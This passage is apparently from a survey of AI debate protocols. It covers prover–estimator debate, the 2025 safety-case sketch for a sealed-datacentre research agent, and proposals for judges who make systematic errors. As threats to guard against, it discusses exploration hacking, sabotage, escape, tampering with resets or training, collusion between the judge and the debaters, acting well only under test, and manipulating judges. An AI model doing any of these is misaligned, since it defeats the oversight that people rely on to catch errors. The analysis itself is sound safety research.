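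*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a simpler protocol that also gets the factor ρ^d. Alice answers every subclaim. Bob checks that her answers support her claim and that the split is stable, then picks the next subclaim himself by a weighted random draw. Suppose Alice asserts that 15 of the 20 drug studies are favourable. If the drug claim is false, at least five of those 15 assertions must be wrong, so Bob finds a false one at least a third of the time by picking among them at random. In general, if Alice's claim is false, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and Alice loses the debate with probability at least ρ^(−d).

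In this version, Bob doesn't need an opinion about where the flaw is. Stability defeats obfuscation because a stable argument for a false conclusion must contain false subclaims in places that a random choice is fairly likely to hit.

### The error in the first preprint

The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the results for the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim regardless of the results for the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who did not co-write the first preprint, found and fixed the error.

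The two definitions differ when estimates go wrong together. Suppose Bob allows a 1% chance that all 15 favourable drug studies are wrong at once. Each study then has a 99% marginal probability of being right, which is close to the truth. But if the first study is wrong, the probability that the second is right drops to zero. The original definition excluded this case because it covered only estimates whose conditional probabilities all stay close to the truth. If the 15 studies each go wrong 1% of the time independently, the chance that five or more are wrong is less than one in a million, so a majority vote looks almost perfectly stable. But if Bob can make them fail together, an error of one percentage point per study can lower the estimate for the main claim by one point or more.

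The preprint required ρ to be below 1, so errors shrank on the way up to the main claim. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can change the verdict. The correction admits more kinds of argument in principle, including chains, but their instability now means smaller rewards and more debates.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some true claims have only unstable arguments, and that an honest Alice cannot reliably win when defending such claims. The protocol cannot distinguish these claims from false ones with unstable arguments, so it rejects both. They describe this as erring on the side of safety and consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

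Barnes, who had discovered obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but objected to the paper's title. In a comment on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that "avoiding obfuscation" was a bit misleading and that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The 2020 report had posed the problem of telling certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. It did not deny that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. According to Barnes, the new protocol does not solve the examples in that report, and its stability condition excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 correction changes the second point only formally, because a chain of claims now meets the condition but the protocol saves no work on it.

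This objection seems right, since the theorems do not show that the long honest physics arguments of 2020 have stable versions. But they do establish that Alice cannot gain on average from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, which earlier recursive protocols did not guarantee for debaters with limited computing power.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can support most of what they know with a short, stable argument. Barnes thought the honest debaters of 2020 might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But there are exceptions. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations may have no argument for its reading of a sentence. The second way is a better protocol,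 which might make it possible to tell when the debaters would quickly find any flaw in an argument. Mathematicians can often tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, so they can reasonably trust a long proof even though every step must hold.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest building stable arguments from independent evidence. If enough independent observations support each basic claim, a majority vote among them makes the argument stable. The judge would then need to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, describes how this can fail when several pieces of evidence share the same flaw, perhaps because they all depend on one bad source. Each piece still has a low error rate, so checking them one at a time does not reveal the problem, but when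 one is wrong, all of them are. The corrected definition of stability allows for correlated errors in the estimates, but it does not help if errors in the evidence itself are correlated and the judge fails to notice.

The protocol also lacks the 2018 proposal's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. Bob answers only with numbers, so unlike the debaters in the vacation example, he cannot raise a consideration that Alice has left out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists such an exchange among the features that its authors hope later work can combine with their protocol.

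### A first attempt at training

Whether people's real questions have stable arguments is an empirical matter. Irving agreed with Barnes that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and said that UK AISI hoped to build datasets that probe for it. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over some baseline. Pfau proposed questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural than another.

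In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with a version of prover–estimator debate. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, and debated questions from QuALITY. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts, and updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

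Neither debater improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied as widely late in training as early on. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a standard measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% even though it had access to the story. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 training steps and did no better.

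Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not automatically give a model something it can learn through gradient-based training, and they call the failure structural instead of a matter of scale. Their evidence only weakly supports the second claim, because they list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and a prover that cannot produce relevant subclaims is not yet taking part in the debate as designed. They also changed the estimator's task by training it for accuracy instead of to win against the prover. They acknowledge that the results do not refute the theory. The experiment did not test obfuscation, since it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. It does show that the protocol is hard to get started, because vague subclaims make the verdicts too noisy for either debater to learn from.

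### The oracle decides what counts as correct

As in doubly-efficient debate, the correct answer is the result the reference computation gives when it uses O's judgements. Here O decides which claims at the bottom of the argument are correct, and the rule M_D then determines which claims above them are correct.

Suppose the drug argument relies on O to judge whether each of the 15 favourable studies is sound. In 12 of them, the researchers stopped collecting data as soon as the results looked good, and the judge sees nothing wrong with that. O therefore accepts all 15, so the correct answer in the theorem's sense is that the drug works. If Bob lowers his estimates for those 12 studies because he understands the flaw, Alice can say that his estimates are too low, and the judge will agree. An honest Alice also has to answer every subclaim as O would, even if she knows O is wrong.

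All the theorem's conditions hold here, since the subclaims are answerable, the vote is stable and O is consistent. At equilibrium Alice still answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, but "correctly" now means in agreement with a mistaken judge. More stability would not help, because ρ measures how errors in Bob's estimates spread, and Bob has made no error by the theorem's standard.

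The theorem's one requirement of the judge is that, for every question, O accepts an argument for yes or an argument for no, but not both. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the announcement, imagined a judge who finds claims probable when their tone is positive and improbable when it is negative. Alice, who writes the subclaims, can choose their tone. Steiner thought Bob might try to predict the judge's probabilities, but these may be inconsistent, so Alice could catch him contradicting either the judge or himself. Bob has a partial defence in the formal protocol, because the judge rules only on the bottom-level claims and Bob can try to estimate the result of the whole computation. But if a pleasant tone makes O accept one argument for yes and another for no, the question has no single correct answer and the theorem does not cover it.

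In his reply to Steiner, Irving separated the question of whether the result of the full reference computation would be safe, even if slightly off, from the question of whether training by debate arrives at such a result. A systematic bias in the judge can make the full computation unsafe before the choice of protocol matters, although Irving hoped some protocols could tolerate certain kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about plans to use these methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

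## The 2025 safety-case sketch and its assumption of good human input

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs an argument, separate from the theorems, that the judge's answers are right. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues worked out where that argument would have to go by sketching a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and car-making, later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

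A safety case starts from one broad claim about the system. Its writers split this into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a proof, a test result or a calculation. They also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undo a claim or its evidence, and explain what the developer has done about them. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) wrote that the team works this way because splitting up a safety claim lets many researchers work on the parts at the same time.

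Much of the evidence the sketch calls for does not exist yet. Buhl and colleagues mostly describe what a developer would have to supply, and in a few places they leave the evidence box blank.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is a language model that is slightly better than people at AI research. An AI company uses it internally for tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 working days, such as choosing how a program that operates a computer should store its context. The sketch excludes questions that require value judgements.

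One copy of the model advises the company's researchers and cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and for perhaps 12 hours it can use the datacentre's computers freely. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues develop the safety argument only for the agent. The adviser would need a similar argument, because it could manipulate or blackmail the people it talks to.

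The 2025 safety-case sketch focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage. The agent might fake data, run misleading experiments or put bugs in the code it delivers. This matters especially because the hope is that early systems of this kind will do research on keeping later, more dangerous systems safe.

Their argument that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm has four main claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
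2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, its error rate does not drift above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincerely mistaken agent counts as dishonest, and one that misleads people with true statements counts as honest.

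### Training that might stop too early

The evidence for the first claim would include a proof that suitable debaters exist and signs that training has levelled off. But training can also level off because a debater is holding back. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce it. For example, Bob might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it.

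The developer therefore needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not exploration hacking. Another is to have a trusted model make many attempts at each move and keep the best, which gives a rough minimum for the improvement that further training should produce. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a robust guarantee from these or any other methods, and called this a major gap.

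A commenter on the version UK AISI posted to a forum thought the gap might contain most of the original problem. In the worst case, the guarantee would have to make a model reveal any secret that people could verify, even a password that the model would practically never produce by trial and error. The commenter doubted that this was much easier than aligning the model in the first place.

An exploration guarantee also makes the judge's accuracy more important. Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration does not necessarily improve results if the reward is bad. Debaters that try every promising strategy will also try the ones that work only because the judge is mistaken.

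### Keeping errors rare and cheap

A trained model may behave differently once people start using it, so to support the third claim, the developer would keep training the agent during use. The system would debate every action, on questions such as whether it is the right next step, and would update the model after every k actions.

The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it answers the question. The company uses the paper only if it passes all n debates.

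Continued training can correct the agent only after it has acted, so the setting must be one in which a few bad actions do little damage. Christiano had called such settings low-stakes. Suppose that a single decision can cost at most L compared with the best available choice. The setting is low-stakes if L·k is small compared with everything at risk. Over T decisions, and ignoring constant factors, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent is at most

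L·k·√T + L·ε′·T

The first term comes from the delay before each update, and the second from errors that remain at equilibrium. With 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The first term therefore shrinks per decision over time, while the second stays constant. Further training will not remove an error that the judge approves of.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues identify three ways the agent could do harm: false papers, malicious code hidden in its output, and escape from the datacentre. They work out only the argument about papers, which is that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and the agent cannot take that many in one run. The resets are meant to stop the agent from building on sabotage in earlier runs.

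Several defeaters concern this set-up. The agent could interfere with the reset or with its own training, and the company might not follow the procedure. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. In the forum discussion, a member of the UK AISI team agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch and described it as a stop-gap. The team had spent less time on this claim because they ultimately wanted an argument that also worked when stakes are high.

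### From the reference computation to the truth

The second claim connects debate to the truth. The developer has no answer key, so Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with the reference computation, M, which produces every possible argument and counterargument and has the judge rule on every path. If each claim splits into 20 subclaims and the argument is six levels deep, M needs 64 million rulings.

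The claim then has two parts. The agent's answers must match M's, apart from small disturbances, and M must give true answers on most tasks even when slightly disturbed.

A theorem can establish the first half, and for this Buhl and colleagues were counting on prover–estimator debate, which was still unpublished and whose main theorem later needed correcting. Because M consists largely of human judgements, no theorem about debate can establish the second half, and Buhl and colleagues "hypothesize" that M would produce correct answers.

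They give three conditions for this: breaking questions into trees of subclaims must be a good way to find the truth, the judgements at the bottom must be accurate, and small changes in probabilities must not overturn the result. They offer no evidence for the last condition, stability, but note that if it failed, prover–estimator debate would be less useful but not unsafe.

The condition about trees may fail for knowledge gained from experience, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. A forum commenter objected more generally that, even if each judge is reasonable, nobody has shown that an enormous structure built from their rulings would produce reasonable results.

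### Why debate asks less of people than ordinary feedback

Charlie Steiner asked why a developer who can assume good human input needs something as complicated as debate, instead of having people supervise the model directly.

The UK AISI team argued that people could give good input on more questions with debate than without it, for two reasons. A judge in a debate hears criticisms that she might never have thought of but can still assess. In recursive debate, she also has to rule on only one small subclaim that the debaters have picked out. The assumption of good human input is weaker here than in ordinary human feedback, but it still concerns whether people are right.

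Buhl and colleagues ask only about systematic errors. These can come from people or from the AI model that simulates their judgements during training.

| What must be true | Proposed evidence | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| People's systematic error about the facts is limited | Trial debates, comparison with known answers, and checks for known biases | No known safe level of error, poor transfer from checkable fields, unknown biases |
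| The AI judge's systematic error about people's judgements is limited | Tests showing that it lacks the ability to scheme | A more capable judge model may have that ability |

Human and AI judge errors can add up. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and the AI judge disagrees with them on 1%, the judge can be wrong on up to 3%.

### Three doubts about evidence on human judges

Trial debates in a field such as mathematics would let the developer compare people's rulings with known answers. But the developer also has to decide how much error is acceptable, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to do that.

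How accurate judges need to be depends partly on how the arguments are structured, so the same judges might be good enough for majority votes but not for long chains of claims. Judges who are wrong about 1% of bottom-level claims could change the result of up to 20% of arguments that form a chain of 20 claims, but at most 4% of arguments that use a majority vote like the one about the drug studies.

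Establishing a low error rate also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that judges are wrong on fewer than one question in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent rulings with no mistakes. The human judges in the reading trials were right in at most 88% of debates, although they ruled on whole debates instead of single subclaims.

Accuracy in one field may not carry over to another. Mathematicians can usually find out that they were wrong and learn from it, but someone who judges whether an AI experiment used a fair comparison may never find out. The datacentre agent's work would require judgements of experimental design, so a good record on proofs is limited evidence that those judgements would be accurate.

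When the correct answers aren't known, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether people's judgements look roughly reasonable and whether they show familiar biases. But experimenters can test only for biases that someone suspects, and if they share a false belief with the judges, judgements based on it will look reasonable to them.

Restricting the agent to AI research should help with moral and emotional bias, but Buhl and colleagues still expect cognitive biases and mistakes in reasoning. They predict that good human input will be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They are "tentatively optimistic" that better tools for judges, better selection of judges and changes to the debate rules could improve it.

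### Debaters choose what the judge sees

An error rate describes performance on one set of questions. Judges may do well on a random sample of research questions and badly on the ones debaters steer them towards. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that human input has to be reliable on the questions people actually judge.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum version, worried that training would push judges towards questions unlike any they had considered before. The judges might give confused answers, or need a long time for philosophical reflection. A debater might even find an input that affects a person the way a jailbreak affects a language model.

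Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that would report uncertainty when a debate moved too far from the questions people usually get right. Long before physicists had a better theory than Newton's, they could see where his had been tested, and Irving thought debaters might also be able to argue about where human judgement stops being reliable. But he conceded that if the questions people most need answered are all beyond that point, the method will not be competitive with less careful ones.

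Another commenter found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining subtle truths to the judge, and thought they would more likely compete to manipulate her. The UK AISI team was also unsure, and wanted to see what happens with models that are better at debate. The team thought that recursive debate favours honesty more than ordinary debate does, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and cannot bury it among many other claims.

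### The AI that stands in for the judge

The developer can measure ordinary mistakes in the AI judge fairly easily by asking people a sample of the same questions and comparing the answers. This only shows whether the model agrees with people, but that is all the second claim in the table requires.

Buhl and colleagues are more concerned that the AI judge might deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Such a judge could answer accurately whenever it recognised a test. They propose to rule this out by showing that the judge is not capable enough at deception and at reasoning about how to reach its goals.

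This may work because the judge does not have to be superhuman. Marie Buhl, writing on the forum as marie db, suggested that the judge needs only human-level ability in a narrow field and might be incapable of exploration hacking. She acknowledged that the sketch does little to address collusion between the debaters and the judge.

However, a model that predicts experts' rulings on AI research has to understand much of what they understand and how they react to arguments. The better it understands these things, the harder it is to argue that it could not deceive anyone. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge model. If it fails, they hope that the measures against scheming by the debaters will also work on the judge.

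### When every judge is right and M is wrong

One of the defeaters can occur even if no judge makes a mistake. Alice might give a term one meaning in one subclaim and a different meaning elsewhere. If a judge sees only the subclaim at the end of one path, nobody can notice the inconsistency.

Suppose the agent argues that a new training method makes a model safe to release. One subclaim is that the method raises the model's accuracy, and Alice supports it with results on questions like those in the training data. Another is that a model with this accuracy is safe to release, which would be true if "accuracy" meant performance on the unfamiliar questions customers ask. Each subclaim is true as its own judge understands it, but together they support a false conclusion because the two judges understand "accuracy" differently.

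This is the ambiguity problem from the iceberg debates of 2019–2020, but here it affects M itself. Running M in full would not expose the fallacy, because M also sends each path to the judge separately. A protocol that reproduced M perfectly would reach the same false conclusion, even with more accurate judges.

Cross-examination guards against shifting definitions, but prover–estimator debate has no equivalent. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two. Until then, a developer would have to choose between this protection and prover–estimator debate's protection against obfuscated arguments.

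### An error budget for one run

In the last step of the argument about sabotage, Buhl and colleagues want the developer to estimate how many bad actions the agent can take, given its error rate, its total number of actions and the number Z that sabotage requires. They call this step straightforward but give no figures.

Suppose that the error rate is 0.001, a run has 1,000 actions, and sabotage takes ten bad ones. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run is

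Σ (from j = 10 to 1,000) C(1,000, j) · 0.001ʲ · 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

where C(1,000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j actions are bad. This is about 1 in 10 million.

The same average allows much worse outcomes. The agent might behave perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and take only bad actions in the other one. Or it might take exactly ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the rest. It could not take ten bad actions in a larger share of runs without exceeding the average. The last column of the table assumes one run a day, each independent of the others.

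| How the errors fall | Average per run | Chance of ten or more in a run | Chance of at least one such run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 25,000 |
| All in one run in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| Ten at a time, in one run in ten | 1 | 1 in 10 | Almost certain |

A judge's systematic errors tend to cluster in this way. The judge in the drug example sees nothing wrong with ending a study as soon as the results look good. In most runs, this does not come up. But if a question calls for hundreds of small experiments, the agent can end each one at a convenient moment, and the judge in the debate will approve every step. All the bad actions then fall in the runs where the judge's mistake matters.

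Repeated checks of the paper fail for the same reason. If each check independently misses a false paper 10% of the time, all five checks in a row will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the judge already believes the paper's false claim, the paper can pass all five. Continued training does not help either, because the agent is rewarded for producing such papers. A developer who relied on the judge's verdicts to count errors would not find these.

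Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if a fully misaligned agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. But an average error rate does not limit how many errors occur in a single run, even if each is assumed to be as harmful as possible. To establish such a limit, the developer would need evidence about the worst runs. Buhl and colleagues also hope, and consider it plausible, that people are less likely to overlook the most serious errors, which would make the remaining ones less harmful, but they give no evidence for this.

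### How safety engineers see it

Feakins and colleagues examine the sketch, among other works, in their critique of safety cases for advanced AI. They draw on long experience in other industries and argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and notation of safety cases without enough of the practice.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI researchers write safety cases. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers usually write one to justify releasing a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not simply because they pass tests at the end.

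They also want the argument to rest on systematic risk management. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and record what remains. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Without this work, a safety case can become what critics call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers already wanted to believe.

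The complaint about timing applies less to the debate sketch than to much of the other work the critics discuss. Buhl and colleagues base their argument on how the developer trains the model, and they have the developer continue training and checking it during use. They also say that a real safety case should state its claims as probabilities. The complaint about risk management is stronger, because the sketch contains no estimates of likelihood, leaves two of its three routes to harm undeveloped, and assigns nobody responsibility for deciding which risks are acceptable.

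Standard practice would also suggest treating each known error by human judges as a hazard. A developer could record which research questions the error affects, how much harm it could do and who is responsible for reducing it, and update the record whenever somebody found a new error. This would turn a general assumption about good human input into a list that others could inspect and criticise, though it would not reveal unknown biases.

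### What correct verdicts leave uncontrolled

Holland and colleagues argue that even if every part of the sketch works and the agent's answers are correct, the agent still has considerable freedom. Many different arguments can usually establish a true conclusion, and a debater can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

They give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so should win. But that debater may also want the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that shows the bridge is unsafe and also suggests neglect. Nobody has asked about the cause, and the opponent has no reason to dispute it.

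In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can leak a little information in each round, and this adds up over a long debate. The opponent can expose the particular strategy studied by looking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, but this requires more work from the verifier. The paper measures how much information a debate carries and does not test whether it would mislead a person. It describes its concern as complementary to safety cases based on debate.

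The error budget for the datacentre agent counts only bad actions, so a paper that contains nothing false but leaves out the most important result might not use any of the budget. Buhl and colleagues recognised that their check of the finished paper could miss true but misleading claims. They thought holding debates on the agent's individual actions would reduce the risk somewhat, but that other methods might also be necessary.

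Pfau described a version of the problem that develops over many requests. Each of the model's answers might be reasonable, but together they could steer the company away from a line of research that the model is trying to hide. As a research direction, without a worked-out method, he suggested looking for a training game in which the model's choice among equally good answers would look random under a limited set of tests, so that the model could not easily favour answers that served a hidden purpose.

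### The verdict on the sketch

Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it. In the forum version, the UK AISI team added that it was not confident the gaps could be closed. The most serious are the lack of exploration guarantees and of evidence that human input is good enough. The team also wanted experiments to test whether debate improves accuracy and whether training reaches equilibrium, and to identify which systematic errors people make in different fields.

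Even a repaired version of the sketch would apply only where causing a disaster takes many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will not meet this condition. They suggest that such a system could generate many candidate actions and debate them before carrying any out, but they regard this as at best a partial solution.

The sketch also proposes combining debate with other arguments based on tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. Several flawed arguments might together make a decent safety case if they are independent. But tests of behaviour are not fully independent of debate if the same people decide what counts as a good answer in both.

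## Proposals for debate that tolerates mistaken judges

The 2025 safety-case sketch needs judges with few systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to show that people meet that standard. Six days after UK AISI posted the sketch to a forum, Irving published *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a short forum post without proofs. It gives a first idea for rules that would tolerate some of these errors.

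### A judge who is wrong in a few unknown places

For the result of the reference computation M to be safe, M has to cope with every mistake made by the human-judgement oracle, H. Irving thinks this is a lot to demand of M, since it would have to find questions that avoid every systematic error. He instead supposes that a developer has a computation that would be safe if H made only random errors, and looks for a change in the rules that keeps it safe under the following assumption:

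H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ assigns each possible question a probability. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong, and a developer can hopefully deal with known errors in other ways.

In Irving's version of the game, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question as accepted or rejected. Whenever a rejected question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The rejected questions can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

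Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions. As before, Alice claims that a drug works because 15 of 20 studies support it, and the judge wrongly accepts 12 of those 15, in which the researchers stopped early. If these are the judge's only mistakes, the assumption holds with ε = 1.2%, so Bob may reject 12 questions. He overwrites the judge's ruling on five of the flawed studies. Only ten of the 20 studies then support the claim, which is not a majority, so Alice loses.

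In general, if Alice's claim is false and the assumption holds, Bob can reject exactly the questions that H gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge made no systematic errors.

Bob can use the same power against a true claim. If all 20 studies are sound and favourable, he can still overwrite 12 rulings and make Alice lose, though with 25 such studies she would keep 13 and win. If her conclusion needs every claim in a chain to hold, a single overwritten answer defeats her. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that survives any ε-fraction of errors.

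The stability condition in prover–estimator debate limits the effect of small errors that may occur in every estimate. Irving's rule deals with completely wrong answers, if they are rare. Both favour arguments with many separate supports and reject some true claims that lack them.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The assumption means little without a specified μ. Irving considers two candidates: the natural distribution of questions people normally face, and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

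These can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely ordinary questions, and the judge gets 1,000 of them wrong. Suppose also that training teaches the debaters to end every debate on one of 500 questions from those 1,000, using each equally often.

| | μ = ordinary questions | μ = questions debaters choose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rate | 1% | 100% |
| Does the assumption hold with ε = 1%? | Yes | No |
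| How many of the 500 may Bob overwrite? | All 500 | 5 |

A developer who tested the judge on ordinary questions would find 99% accuracy, while every verdict in training depended on a mistake.

With the natural distribution, Bob's power to overwrite solves this problem but creates another. If the debates concern a specialised field that accounts for half a percent of ordinary questions, Bob's allowance covers the whole field. Even if the judge answers every question in it correctly, Bob can overwrite all the rulings, so Alice cannot win with any argument that rests on them. With the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers that matter, which makes the protocol useful again. But the developer then has to assume that people are right on 99% of the questions that two skilled opponents choose to ask them, which is much harder to believe.

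Irving notes that the induced distribution is always known, because a developer can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, while the natural distribution may not be known. In both cases, he says, it remains an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions. The induced distribution also changes as the debaters learn, so a measurement made halfway through training may not describe the questions asked at the end.

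### A snapshot of Bob

Bob's classifier must also exist in a usable form, because it has to rule on every possible question and there are far too many to list. For questions 100 bits long, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

Irving borrows a device from cross-examination, in which the rules preserve a copy of a debater at an earlier moment.

1. Alice and Bob receive the question under debate.
2. The protocol takes a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff.
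3. Anyone can use Cliff as the classifier by asking him whether to reject a question y. The protocol restores the snapshot after each answer, so Cliff cannot adapt to what he has already heard.
4. The protocol draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Step 4 requires no human judgement, since only Cliff has to answer. If the limit is 1%, 1,000 sampled questions should produce about ten rejections, or about 20 if Cliff rejects twice the permitted share. Alice and Bob both start from a point after the snapshot, so they can anticipate what Cliff will do and plan around it.

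The difficulty is how much Cliff has to work out before the debate begins. Without having seen Alice's argument, he must recognise every question that she might use and that the judge would get wrong. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree of subclaims, but doesn't know how to do this. The same question may come up for the judge in two branches, so the protocol can't simply divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

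Bob's limited computing power is a further problem, because he can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and people's mistakes may not form such a set. Irving's intuition was that some meaningful guarantee would survive, but he was not confident.

### Choosing ε

Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε when many questions put to the judge have no known answers. Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. A team with more expertise and time could re-examine a sample of questions, which would give some idea of ε if the developer also knew μ. If the team re-examined 300 random questions and never disagreed with the original judges, the developer could be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of μ. This check would not detect errors that the team and the judges share.

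Irving's other answer was to raise ε, the allowance for error, until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but people may be wrong more often than that ε allows.

Wei Dai also offered an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program halts, a question no algorithm can answer in general. The debate is about one program, T, and μ gives every program equal weight. T and closely related programs make up a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overwrite all of the oracle's answers about them. Alice can then win only if she can settle the question without the oracle.

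The analogy requires Bob to choose his classifier after seeing the question, as he does in the snapshot protocol. It also requires μ to be spread over all programs. If μ contained only the questions that arise in debates about T, Bob could overwrite only a few of them. The objection therefore applies to the natural distribution, where the assumption about people is easiest to accept.

In the comments on *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025), which sets out the team's research agenda, a reader asked which errors would not count as systematic once a model of the judge became detailed enough. The team replied that the ε-assumption avoids having to classify them. It also described a gentler use of the idea, in which the protocol tests whether some choice of wrong answers within the ε-fraction could reverse the verdict, and reports uncertainty if so. Neither a false claim nor a true claim with too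 little support would then receive a verdict, which is safer than rewarding either side.

### Juries and shared mistakes

A developer could also try to reduce how often the judge errs. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, explained in a 2026 Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. He called juries a partial remedy that helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

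The underlying mathematics is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each of n jurors is right with probability p, independently of the others, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ (over k > n/2) C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

As the jury grows, this rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

| Chance that one juror is right | Jury of 3 | Jury of 11 |
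|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |

The last row covers the question of whether 91 is prime in a population where 80% of people think it is. One person picked at random gets it right one time in five, while a jury of 11 gets it right about once in 86. The jury does worse, even though its members vote independently, because most people get this question wrong.

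Juries whose members average 90% accuracy can therefore have very different error rates. If every question fools one person in ten, a jury of 11 is wrong about three times in 10,000. But suppose that one question in eight fools 80% of people and the others fool nobody. Individual jurors still average a 10% error rate, but the jury's is 12.4%. If debaters can steer every dispute to the misleading questions, the jury will be wrong almost 99% of the time.

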